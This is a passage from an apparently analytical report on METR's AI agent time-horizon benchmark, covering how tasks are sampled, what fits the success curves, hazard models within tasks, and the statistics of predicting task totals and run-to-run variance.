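METR also switched to new testing software at the same time. It ran several models on the same tasks with the old and new software, and concluded that the switch explained only a small part of the changes. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The large falls for GPT-4 may also be related to where its horizon lies. Nguyen and Fithian later found that METR's tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a small change in measured ability changes a horizon in that range by a lot.

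Most of the new horizons were inside the old confidence intervals, which were wide. The main benefit of the revision was to tighten the upper ends of the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the additional long tasks reduced the upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Running out of long tasks

This improvement did not last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build longer ones. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

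The longest tasks in the suite are less than 32 hours long. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 would complete 37% of 30-hour tasks, so most of the lower half of its success curve lies beyond the suite. An agent with a 32-hour horizon would complete 51% of them. Of the 31 tasks that are eight hours or longer, the agent with the 32-hour horizon would be expected to complete only about four more than the other agent. A few lucky results, or a few tasks with the wrong listed length, could hide or double that difference.

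In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. Kinniment and colleagues were interested in abilities that could speed up AI research, so the update covers a narrower field than software work in general. They rated task difficulty using both estimates and baselines. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the much longer tasks as estimates, so those lengths probably have the wide margins of error that METR found for its earlier estimates.

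Some of the open-ended tasks depend on judgement and have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR can rate the quality of a result without knowing how long the task would take a person, but it can't place such a rating on the same scale as a time horizon.

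Suitable tasks may also be rare at greater lengths. Cotra argues that people can usually split a month-long software project among team members, which is much harder with a one-hour debugging task. If so, many of the longest projects would count as collections of shorter tasks under METR's rule that a task must be a coherent unit. The long projects that qualify as single tasks, such as a year spent on one hard mathematical problem, may be unlike most long projects in companies. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

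### What better sampling would cost

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Witkin puts the pay at $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for working quickly and successfully. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend several weeks on a task, since they might have to leave their jobs.

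In the example with 200 tasks, timing one person on every task would take about 600 hours for the proportional sample and 3,500 hours for the log-even one. The larger total exceeds the time spent on all the baselines in the original study. Three quarters of it comes from the 30 tasks longer than 40 hours. Three successful baselines for each of those 30 tasks would cost about $390,000 at METR's minimum rate, and considerably more if people failed as often as they did in the original study.

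METR could save money by stopping people after a fixed time and treating unfinished attempts as censored. Suppose a task has a median time of 80 hours and a σ of 0.78, the spread METR found between baseliners. People would take 108 hours on average if allowed to finish. Stopping them at 40 hours would cut the average to 38 hours, about a third as long, and each attempt would still give about half as much information about the median. But only 19% of people would finish within 40 hours, so if METR hired five, there would be a 35% chance that none of them finished. The results would then give only a lower bound on the task's length. A 20-hour limit would save nothing, because the extra attempts needed for the same precision would cancel out the savings, and the chance that none of five people finished would rise to 82%.

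Time limits also make the result depend on the assumed distribution, because fitting a censored likelihood means inferring most people's times from those of the fastest few. If the true distribution has a heavier tail than a lognormal, this inference could be badly wrong. Pay can also affect the measured times. Witkin points out that METR gave its speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so a typical baseliner paid by the hour could earn more by working slowly.

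Expert estimates are much cheaper, and METR could calibrate them by timing people on some of the long tasks. If the estimates averaged twice the actual times, METR could halve the estimates for the untimed tasks. It should choose which tasks to time at random, because the tasks whose estimates it can already check are probably easier to estimate.

With a limited budget, METR would learn more about this bias by timing many tasks once than by timing a few repeatedly. Eighteen successful baselines on tasks above 40 hours would cost roughly $78,000. Timing six tasks with three people each would determine the average bias to within a factor of about 1.6 (one standard error), while timing 18 tasks once each would narrow this to about 1.4. Both factors assume METR's σ of 1.05 for estimates, which comes mostly from shorter tasks and may be too small for longer ones. Correcting for the average bias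 would still leave a random error in the estimate for each untimed task.

Publishing weights takes almost no work, and METR already shows each task's weight on its website, but those weights correct only for family size. METR could also fix the total weight for each doubling of task length in advance. New long tasks would then reduce the noise at the top of the range without changing how much each range of lengths counts. A second set of weights, based on a company's task records, would give an estimate of success on that company's mix of lengths. Neither set of weights would have fully prevented the January 2026 shifts, because new tasks can also differ from old ones of the same length in subject and difficulty. To limit those differences, METR would need to decide on the mix of subjects at each length before choosing the tasks.

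## How success falls as tasks get longer

If a benchmark has plenty of tasks near the length where an agent succeeds half the time, almost any sensible success curve gives a similar 50% horizon. These curves can still differ a lot at higher success rates, which matter more to anyone who wants to rely on an agent. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task.

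### The tail of METR's curve

METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which makes it log-logistic in task length itself:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* is much longer than the horizon *h*, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the success rate S(t) is close to (h/t)^β, a power law with tail index β. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.8, success falls to 36% at 24 hours, 14% at 120 hours and 2.5% at 1,200 hours. Far beyond the horizon, each doubling of task length divides this agent's success rate by only 1.74.

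Failures on short tasks follow the same pattern in reverse. When *t* is much shorter than *h*, the failure rate is close to (t/h)^β, so halving the length of a task divides the failure rate by only 1.74. High reliability therefore requires very short tasks. The horizon for any success rate *p* is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With the same agent, this gives an 80% horizon of 2.1 hours and a 99% horizon of 2.3 minutes.

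### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute that a person would need for the task, which gives

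S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes 25% of 24-hour tasks and about 6% of 48-hour ones. Ord attributes this to longer tasks having more subtasks, since failing any one of them fails the whole task.

The table gives the task lengths at which an agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches various success rates.

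| Success rate | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 seconds | 1 minute |
| 99% | 2.3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 80% | 2.1 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 68 hours | 28 hours |
| 1% | 3,700 hours | 80 hours |

The two curves' 80% horizons differ by a factor of 1.8 and their 99% horizons by a factor of 4.5. The task length at which an agent succeeds 1% of the time is two weeks of work under one curve and about two years under the other.

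Even a direct test could hardly distinguish the two curves at a 99% success rate. On tasks of 2.3 minutes, the failure rate is 1% under the log-logistic curve and 0.2% under a constant hazard. Over 200 such tasks, the expected number of failures is two under the log-logistic curve and less than one under a constant hazard. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. If the shape of the curve stays the same, all three horizons would double at the same rate. The 99% horizon would still be more than eight doublings below the 50% horizon under the log-logistic curve, and about six below it under a constant hazard.

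### Declining hazards

If we read METR's curve as a survival curve, its hazard falls as the task goes on. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.8, the hazard is about 10% an hour after 1 hour, 3% after 12 hours and 0.7% after 100. A constant hazard with the same horizon would be 6% an hour.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested for such a decline in a blog post by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. The Weibull adds one parameter, *k*, to the constant hazard:

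S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls over time if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model and an even lower value, about 0.37, for people.

The next month Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. The values of *k* clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, so progress had come from a lower hazard at every point in the task.

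For the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose a person with a *k* of 0.37 and an agent with a *k* of 0.6 have the same horizon. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 20% of the time and the agent 6%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 74% of the time and the agent 84%.

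Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because it had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. A low *k*, like a person's, would have explained this, but its fitted *k* was similar to other models'. Ord suspects that there is too little data on any one model to estimate its *k* well.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve. The log-logistic fit slightly better, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Two curves can be close in the middle and still differ greatly at the ends. For example, a Weibull with a *k* of 0.58 has the same height and steepness at 12 hours as a log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8, but its 99% horizon is 28 seconds instead of 2.3 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

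### Eleven other curves for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR tried 11 alternatives to its standard curve, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. One alternative was the Weibull, and another assumed that an agent fails at least one in 200 attempts at even the easiest task. Others used no formula and averaged or smoothed the success rates on tasks of similar length. Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most other models' horizons varied less.

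Most of the alternatives shortened the 50% horizons of recent models, and many lengthened their 80% horizons, which suggests that the standard curve is too flat. METR traced this to occasional failures on very easy tasks. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a curve that predicts near-certain success on a task the agent failed. A failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood about ten times as much as one at 50%. A flatter curve reduces this penalty by predicting more failures on easy tasks, but it also extends further into longer tasks, where METR has little data to constrain it.

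METR checked this by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this made the agent's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

An error in METR's procedure had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fit penalized steep slopes too heavily. Correcting the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and presumably explains most of the fall in Opus 4.6's published figure from about 14.5 hours to 12.

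METR tested which curve predicts best by leaving out an agent's attempts at each family of tasks in turn, fitting each curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the results left out. The most accurate curve was a logistic with the same slope for every agent. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with other measures of accuracy, and the shared slope did best on 11 of 12. Estimates of an agent's own slope seem to be so noisy that a slope averaged across agents predicts better.

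METR's published figures make it possible to work out what three of these curves imply for Opus 4.6 at higher reliability.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 seconds |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.1 minutes |

In the table, the longest 50% horizon is less than 1.5 times the shortest, and the same is true at 80%, but the longest 99% horizon is 16 times the shortest. The shared slope gives the shortest 50% horizon but by far the longest 99% horizon. Judging by the held-out tasks, the shared slope is the best choice for predicting success within METR's range of task lengths, but those tasks provide little evidence about whether it is right at 99%.

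### Different tasks or a changing hazard

METR compares an agent's success on one-hour tasks with its success on different, 12-hour tasks, rather than observing the agent at the first and twelfth hours of the same task. Ord and Hamilton, however, argue as if the curve across many tasks showed the course of a single task.

Suppose that half of all tasks, whatever their length, are hard for an agent and have a half-life of three hours, while the other half are easy and have a half-life of 48 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent completes 45% of 12-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 20% success at 24 hours and 4% at 48, but the actual rates are 36% and 25%. Nearly all the successes at those lengths come from the easy tasks, whose hazard was low from the start, so the hazard across all tasks appears to decline.

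Ord had mentioned this possibility in the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it can account for METR's curve exactly. Any log-logistic curve with a β of 1 or less is an average of constant-hazard curves. The case where β is 1 is the easiest to check. If each task has its own constant hazard λ, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h, the average success rate is

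∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with a β of 1. A smaller β requires hazards that differ more from task to task.

The same curve is also compatible with hazards that rise. Zhao gives each task a difficulty *Z*, which multiplies a Weibull hazard, so that the chance of success on one task is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

where *s* sets the unit of time. By choosing a suitable distribution for *Z*, one can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β from any *k* that is at least as large as β. Opus 4.6 has a β of about 0.6, so a *k* of 0.6, 1 or 2 would all fit perfectly. More tasks would not help, because the curves are identical at every length. Only a β above 1, which means an 80% horizon longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon, would show that *k* is above 1.

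Hamilton's Weibull results have the same problem. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a *k* of 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.6 that Ord reported for AI models. A fitted *k* below 1 is therefore not evidence that the hazard declines within a task.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao used METR's repeated runs of each task to estimate *k*. If two runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, the chance that both succeed is

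p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every difficulty, so it also holds for the average over difficulties. The curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary success curve shifted towards shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/k), and we can calculate *k* from the size of the shift.

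For example, suppose the agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.8 attempts each 12-hour task twice. Both attempts succeed on 36% of tasks if the hazard within each task is constant, on 43% if *k* is 2, and on 33% if *k* is 0.8. The more an agent's runs on the same task agree, the higher the estimate of *k*.

Zhao applied this to METR's original and revised suites. In the main analyses, no AI model had a 95% confidence interval for *k* entirely below 1, so repeated runs give no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. On the original suite, all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely above 1, which suggests that their hazards rise within tasks. GPT-5's *k* was about 3.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.

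Results on the revised suite are less consistent. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals for *k* entirely above 1 when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only those with measured human times. For five of the ten, METR had enough runs from different batches for a separate check, and three of these had intervals entirely above 1. Opus 4.6 had a *k* of about 1.8 in this check, but its interval just included 1.

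These estimates depend heavily on the runs being independent. If several runs start together and the same server fault stops them all, they will agree more often than independent runs would, and the estimate of *k* will be too high. Zhao tried to avoid this by pairing runs from batches that started at least an hour apart, but that doesn't help if a shared cause lasts for days. Zhao also tested for extra agreement within batches, but the test had little chance of detecting a moderate amount.

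The method also assumes that difficulty relative to length varies no more among long tasks than among short ones, and that METR's choice of which tasks to repeat did not depend on both length and difficulty. If METR reran the harder long tasks more often, for instance, the estimate could be wrong. Zhao's estimator also assumes that the success curve across tasks is log-logistic. None of these assumptions can be confirmed from METR's data alone. Random error in the task lengths would probably make *k* look too low, so correcting for it would strengthen the case for a *k* above 1.

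Even a reliable *k* above 1 could mean two things. Errors might build up during a task, so that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. Or the hazard might stay constant during a task, while the difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The second explanation seems to fit GPT-5's result better. A *k* of 3.3 would mean that doubling the length of a task multiplies its total hazard by about ten, which is a lot for accumulating errors to explain. More plausibly, many tasks contain something the agent either can or can't do, since its runs on the same task so often all succeed or all fail.

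Separating the two explanations would require giving an agent the same task at several lengths. For example, a tester could stop a 16-hour task at its two-hour, four-hour and eight-hour milestones, score each one, and repeat the whole run many times.

### Errors within a run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an AI model's mistakes lead to further mistakes, an effect called "self-conditioning". They studied it with a simple artificial task in which a model only had to carry out a long series of steps. They also read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These benchmark figures are rough because people can disagree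 about whether a given step was correct.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also finds several results consistent with a hazard that rises after an error. It cites a collection of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely noticed their own errors. Most of this evidence is observational, so difficult tasks may cause both the first mistake and the later failure. Experiments that insert an error into an agent's history are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers choose where the error goes.

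The same paper sets out a simple model of how this could work. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose each clean step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and each contaminated step has a 10% chance of ending the run in failure. If the agent also has a 5% chance of correcting the error at each contaminated step, the hazard starts at zero, rises as errors appear and levels off at about 0.65% per step. If the chance of correction is 50%, the hazard levels off at 0.16%, and the agent lasts about four times as many steps. So an agent's hazard can rise early in a run and then stay nearly constant, and better error correction can lengthen its horizon even if it makes mistakes just as often.

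*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the hazard accelerates, and advises companies to expect worse results than a constant hazard implies. It measures an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. But if each step succeeded independently with probability 0.61, only about 2% of eight-step runs would succeed. The projections must therefore either average over agents or tasks with very different reliabilities, which makes a hazard appear to decline, or use "reliability" in another sense. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It concludes that runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

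### The typical task and the average task

Differences in difficulty also complicate the meaning of an 80% horizon. Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using a model in which a task's difficulty for AI depends partly on its length and partly on chance. The random part was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

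There are then two ways to define the 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of ordinary difficulty. The average horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks, including unusually hard and unusually easy ones. The two definitions agree at 50%, where the hard tasks lower the average as much as the easy ones raise it. At 80%, the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because the agent already completes most tasks. The average horizon is therefore shorter, and it is more relevant to someone who doesn't know in advance how hard a task will be.

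Moss found that the typical 80% horizon was roughly ten or more times the average one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the average was 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had measured typical tasks and had overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

A METR researcher replied that METR's curve is closer to the average, because METR fits it to every task of a given length, easy or hard. Moss accepted that describing METR's curve as typical had been wrong. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher put Moss's typical 80% horizon at about 110 minutes, Moss's average 80% horizon at about five minutes, and METR's at 42 minutes. The researcher could not explain why the average was so low.

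A rough calculation supports METR on this point. It starts from a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, METR's figure for Opus 4.5 on the revised suite, and a typical 80% horizon of 110 minutes. If tasks vary in difficulty by the factor of 4.7 that Moss estimated, the average 80% horizon is about an hour, much closer to METR's 42 minutes than to five minutes. Moss's model also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones, which may account for the rest of the gap.

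Moss's estimate of the spread in difficulty may be too large because it treats METR's task lengths as exact, so errors in the lengths look like differences in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model but estimated the spread using only tasks that people had completed, leaving out those with guessed lengths. The statistician's average 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

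## Predicting one task and predicting a total

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so even a well-fitted success curve may predict the result of any one task poorly. A company that gives an agent a hundred tasks may care less about each result than about how many tasks the agent completes and how many hours of work remain. Totals like these are often easier to predict than their parts, because predictions that are too high offset others that are too low. How much the errors cancel depends on the tail of the distribution and on what the tasks have in common.

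### When errors cancel

Suppose a team has *n* tasks whose lengths are independent, so knowing that one ran late gives no information about the others. Each length has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of *s*. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a variance of *n*s² and a standard deviation of *s*√*n*. The expected total, *n*μ, grows faster than that. The relative error of the total, meaning its standard deviation divided by its expected value, is therefore *s*/μ divided by √*n*. For lognormal tasks this is

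relative error = √(exp(σ²) − 1) / √n

With a σ of 1, the relative error is 131% for one task and 13% for the total of 100 tasks. With a σ of 2, it is 732% for one task and 73% for the total of 100, and the team would need about 3,100 tasks to reduce the error of the total to 13%. With 100 tasks and a σ of 2, most totals fall somewhat short of the expected value and a few exceed it by a lot.

SiP's task lengths have a σ of about 1.3. Someone who knew only the average length could predict the length of a single task with a relative error of about 210%, and the total of 100 tasks with a relative error of 21%. Using the developers' estimates would reduce the error for the total to about 14% if the errors in those estimates were independent.

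This calculation needs a finite variance, which a power law with a tail index α between 1 and 2 does not have. One can still measure the typical error, for example by the width of the range that holds the middle half of possible totals. As a share of the total, this error shrinks only in proportion to *n*<sup>−(1 − 1/α)</sup>. With an index of 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as many tasks instead of four times as many. With the index of 1.3 that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT cost overruns, it takes about 20 times as many, and with 1.1 more than 2,000 times as many.

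The ordinary square-root rule fails here because the longest task's share of the total shrinks slowly as the number of tasks grows. With an index of 1.5, the longest of 1,000 tasks is typically around 100 times the starting length of the tail, and the expected total is 3,000 times that length. For 8,000 tasks, the multiples are around 400 and 24,000, so the longest task's share has only halved, from 3.3% to 1.7%. An upper limit on task length makes the variance finite again, but the square-root rule applies only when a collection is large enough to contain several tasks near the limit.

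A known large task causes the same problem even without a heavy tail. Suppose a plan has 99 one-day tasks and one 100-day task, each with a relative error of 50%. The total has a relative error of 25%, nearly all of it from the long task. If the 199 days were all one-day tasks, the error would be 3.5%.

### Errors that all tasks share

Independence is the least plausible assumption, because tasks in one project usually have the same team, client and code. Suppose every task still has a σ of 1, but 9% of the variance in the logarithm of its length comes from a factor common to all of them, such as an unfamiliar framework that slows the whole team. The standard deviation of that factor on the log scale, τ, is 0.3. However many tasks there are, the relative error of the total can't fall below

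√(exp(τ²) − 1) = 31%

| Number of tasks | σ = 1, independent | σ = 2, independent | σ = 1, 9% of variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131% | 732% | 131% |
| 10 | 41% | 231% | 51% |
| 100 | 13% | 73% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 23% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 7% | 31% |

A shared factor this small would be hard to notice in a plot of individual tasks. But however many tasks share it, their total can't be predicted more precisely than the total of 18 independent tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the total is less predictable than that of 1,000 independent tasks with a σ of 2.

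Direct measurements of how strongly overruns correlate within a team or project would show where this floor lies. Indirect evidence suggests it is well above zero. In both SiP and CESAW, some people consistently estimated too high and others too low, so the errors in one person's tasks don't cancel out. SiP's estimates also became safer over the years, so tasks from the same period share an error. Jørgensen and Sjøberg warn that estimates for several projects may be inaccurate for the same reasons, and suggest giving such projects less weight when judging the uncertainty of a new one.

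Their 145 tasks show how much narrower the range is for an average than for one task when errors are independent. They measured error as the gap between actual and estimated effort, divided by whichever was smaller. The average error was −0.10 and the standard deviation was 0.51. If the errors are normal, the next task has a 90% chance of taking between 52% and 174% of its estimate. The corresponding range for the average error is −0.17 to −0.03, a twelfth as wide as the range for one task's error. If errors within projects were correlated, the range for one task would be about the same, but the range calculated here for the average would be too narrow.

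A company can estimate the floor from its own records by comparing projects. Suppose single tasks have a relative error of 131%, and projects of 50 tasks have a relative error of 40%. If the tasks were independent, the project error would be only 19%. An error of 40% implies an average correlation of 0.075 between tasks in a project, and a floor of 36% however many tasks a project has. CESAW covers 45 projects, so this calculation should be possible with its data.

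### Means add, but medians do not

Bernhardsson gives the example of a task that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, so its median is one week. Two such tasks have nine equally likely combinations, with totals of 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 weeks. The median total is 2.5 weeks, more than twice the median for one task. The mean total is 7/3 weeks, twice the mean of 7/6 for one task. Means add even when tasks are correlated, so a shared factor makes a total less certain without changing its expected value.

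The gap grows with the skew. Bernhardsson gives an example of three tasks that each have a median of one week, with σ of 0.5, 1 and 2. The median total is 4.0 weeks and the mean is 10.2, of which the most uncertain task contributes 7.4. That task has a 1% chance of taking more than 105 weeks, and the three together have a 1% chance of taking more than 108. Adding four more tasks with a σ of 0.5 or 1 raises the 1% figure only to 113 weeks. Anyone trying to avoid a disastrous overrun should therefore look for the most uncertain task, which may not be the one with the longest estimate.

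Developers' estimates are often close to the median, as they were in Bernhardsson's data. Adding them up gives a total that is too low, and the overrun becomes more certain as the number of tasks grows. For 100 independent tasks with a median of one day and a σ of 1, the estimates add up to 100 days. The expected total is 165 days with a standard deviation of 22, so the team will almost never finish within 100. A manager can predict the total quite well, but has to multiply the sum of the estimates by 1.65 to do so.

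### Estimating from parts or from the whole

Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* distinguishes two ways to estimate a project. In bottom-up estimation, the estimator estimates each activity separately and adds the results. In top-down estimation, the estimator uses properties of the whole project to estimate the total, then divides it among the activities.

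Bottom-up estimation benefits from errors cancelling out. Suppose a project has 20 equal parts and each estimate is the median for its part, with an error σ of 0.7, roughly SiP's figure. If the errors are independent, their random part adds up to only 18% of the total. However, the project will take 28% longer on average than the sum of the estimates, because the estimates are medians. Unlisted work increases the shortfall, since its estimate is zero.

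A top-down estimate based on similar finished projects avoids both problems, because the recorded totals already include the long tasks, the forgotten work and delays that affected every part. But a company may have only three or four comparable projects, and with a heavy tail their average predicts the next one poorly. Bernhardsson has found that a gut feeling, based on nervousness about unexpected risks, is "vastly more accurate" than adding up subprojects for anything longer than a few weeks. This is one developer's experience, but it is plausible given the arithmetic, because a nervous estimator is allowing for the most uncertain part.

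Whether a team works from the parts or the whole, a tendency to guess low carries over to the total. Hannay, in *Better Software Effort Estimation*, reports that software estimates are generally too low, that professionals are more confident in them than they should be, and that the same person may judge the same project differently on separate occasions. Only the last of these errors averages out. Hannay separates them with a skill score taken from research on forecasting:

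skill = r² − (r − s_Y/s_O)² − ((Ȳ − Ō)/s_O)²

Here *r* is the correlation between estimates and actual effort, s_Y and s_O are their standard deviations, and Ȳ and Ō are their means. A perfect forecaster gets a score of 1, and one who always gives the true average gets 0. The second term penalizes estimates that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes estimates that are too high or too low on average.

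Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the estimates vary by the right amount for that correlation, and they are too low by half a standard deviation of actual effort. The score is 0.64 − 0 − 0.25, or 0.39. For one project, the consistent underestimate accounts for 41% of the expected squared error. For the average of 100 independent projects, it accounts for 99%, because averaging divides the random part of the squared error by 100. A company that plans many projects therefore gains more from correcting the average error than from making each estimate more precise.

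### What changes when an agent tries again

An agent's result on a task is a success or a failure, so its variance is finite and no single result can dominate a count. A success rate can therefore stabilize as tasks accumulate, even though task lengths are heavy-tailed. But a rate can be stable for different reasons, and the reason matters. In METR's results on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

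Suppose there are 90 such tasks, and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the 30 with mixed results. Its expected score is 45 out of 90. If METR reran the same 90 tasks, only the results on those 30 could change, and the score would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points. For 90 new tasks of the same length, it is 5.3 points in both cases, because nobody knows how many of the new tasks GPT-5 can do. A score that barely changes when a benchmark is rerun may therefore still predict performance on new work imprecisely.

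*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variance in agents' results into a part between tasks, because some are harder, and a part within tasks, because agents are inconsistent. More runs per task reduce only the second part. If a tester runs each of *n* tasks *r* times to estimate success on all tasks of that kind, the expected squared error is

b² + (V_between + V_within / r) / n

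where *b* is any error that all the tasks share, for example because a benchmark's tasks are neater than real work. In the GPT-5 example, V_between is 0.167 and V_within is 0.083. Leaving *b* aside, the standard error is 5.3 points with one run per task, 4.5 with six runs and 4.3 with unlimited runs. Doubling the number of tasks and running each once would reduce it to 3.7. Neither more tasks nor more runs would reduce *b*.

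Nguyen and Fithian grouped each AI model's runs on the same task across METR's whole suite and found that 83% of these groups were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If METR's success curves were correct and the runs independent, about 60% would have been unanimous. The expected figure is high because many tasks are far shorter or longer than a model's horizon. Six independent runs with a 95% chance of success each all succeed 74% of the time, whereas six coin flips agree only 3% of the time. The other 23 percentage points come from something the runs share besides the task's length. Some tasks are harder for every model, and some suit one model better than another. A server fault could also make runs agree, though Zhao's weak test for such shared causes found no excess agreement overall.

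This consistency makes several successes in a row much more likely than they would be if runs were independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Across models, this length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For an agent with a slope of 0.86, it would be about seven times shorter if every task of a given length had the same chance of success.

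Agents on other benchmarks are less consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve 15.5% of tasks every time, 37% only some of the time, and the rest never. For a stronger agent that averaged 63.5%, the share with mixed results was 27%. The tasks still differed greatly in difficulty. If the first agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would solve only 0.5% of them all five times and 88% at least once, compared with 52.9% in the study. Princeton researchers who track agents' reliability also report that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently.

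The averages varied much less than the single results. Each configuration's score typically had a standard deviation of one to two percentage points across the ten runs, although the gap between the best and worst run was as large as 6.0 points. Setting the models to always choose their most likely output, which should make them deterministic, did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies.

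Early agents showed the same contrast. Six runs of *SWE-agent* (2024) on a smaller version of the benchmark scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that about half the variance in scores on another benchmark was between runs of the same task. Rankings were still stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two halves of the data.

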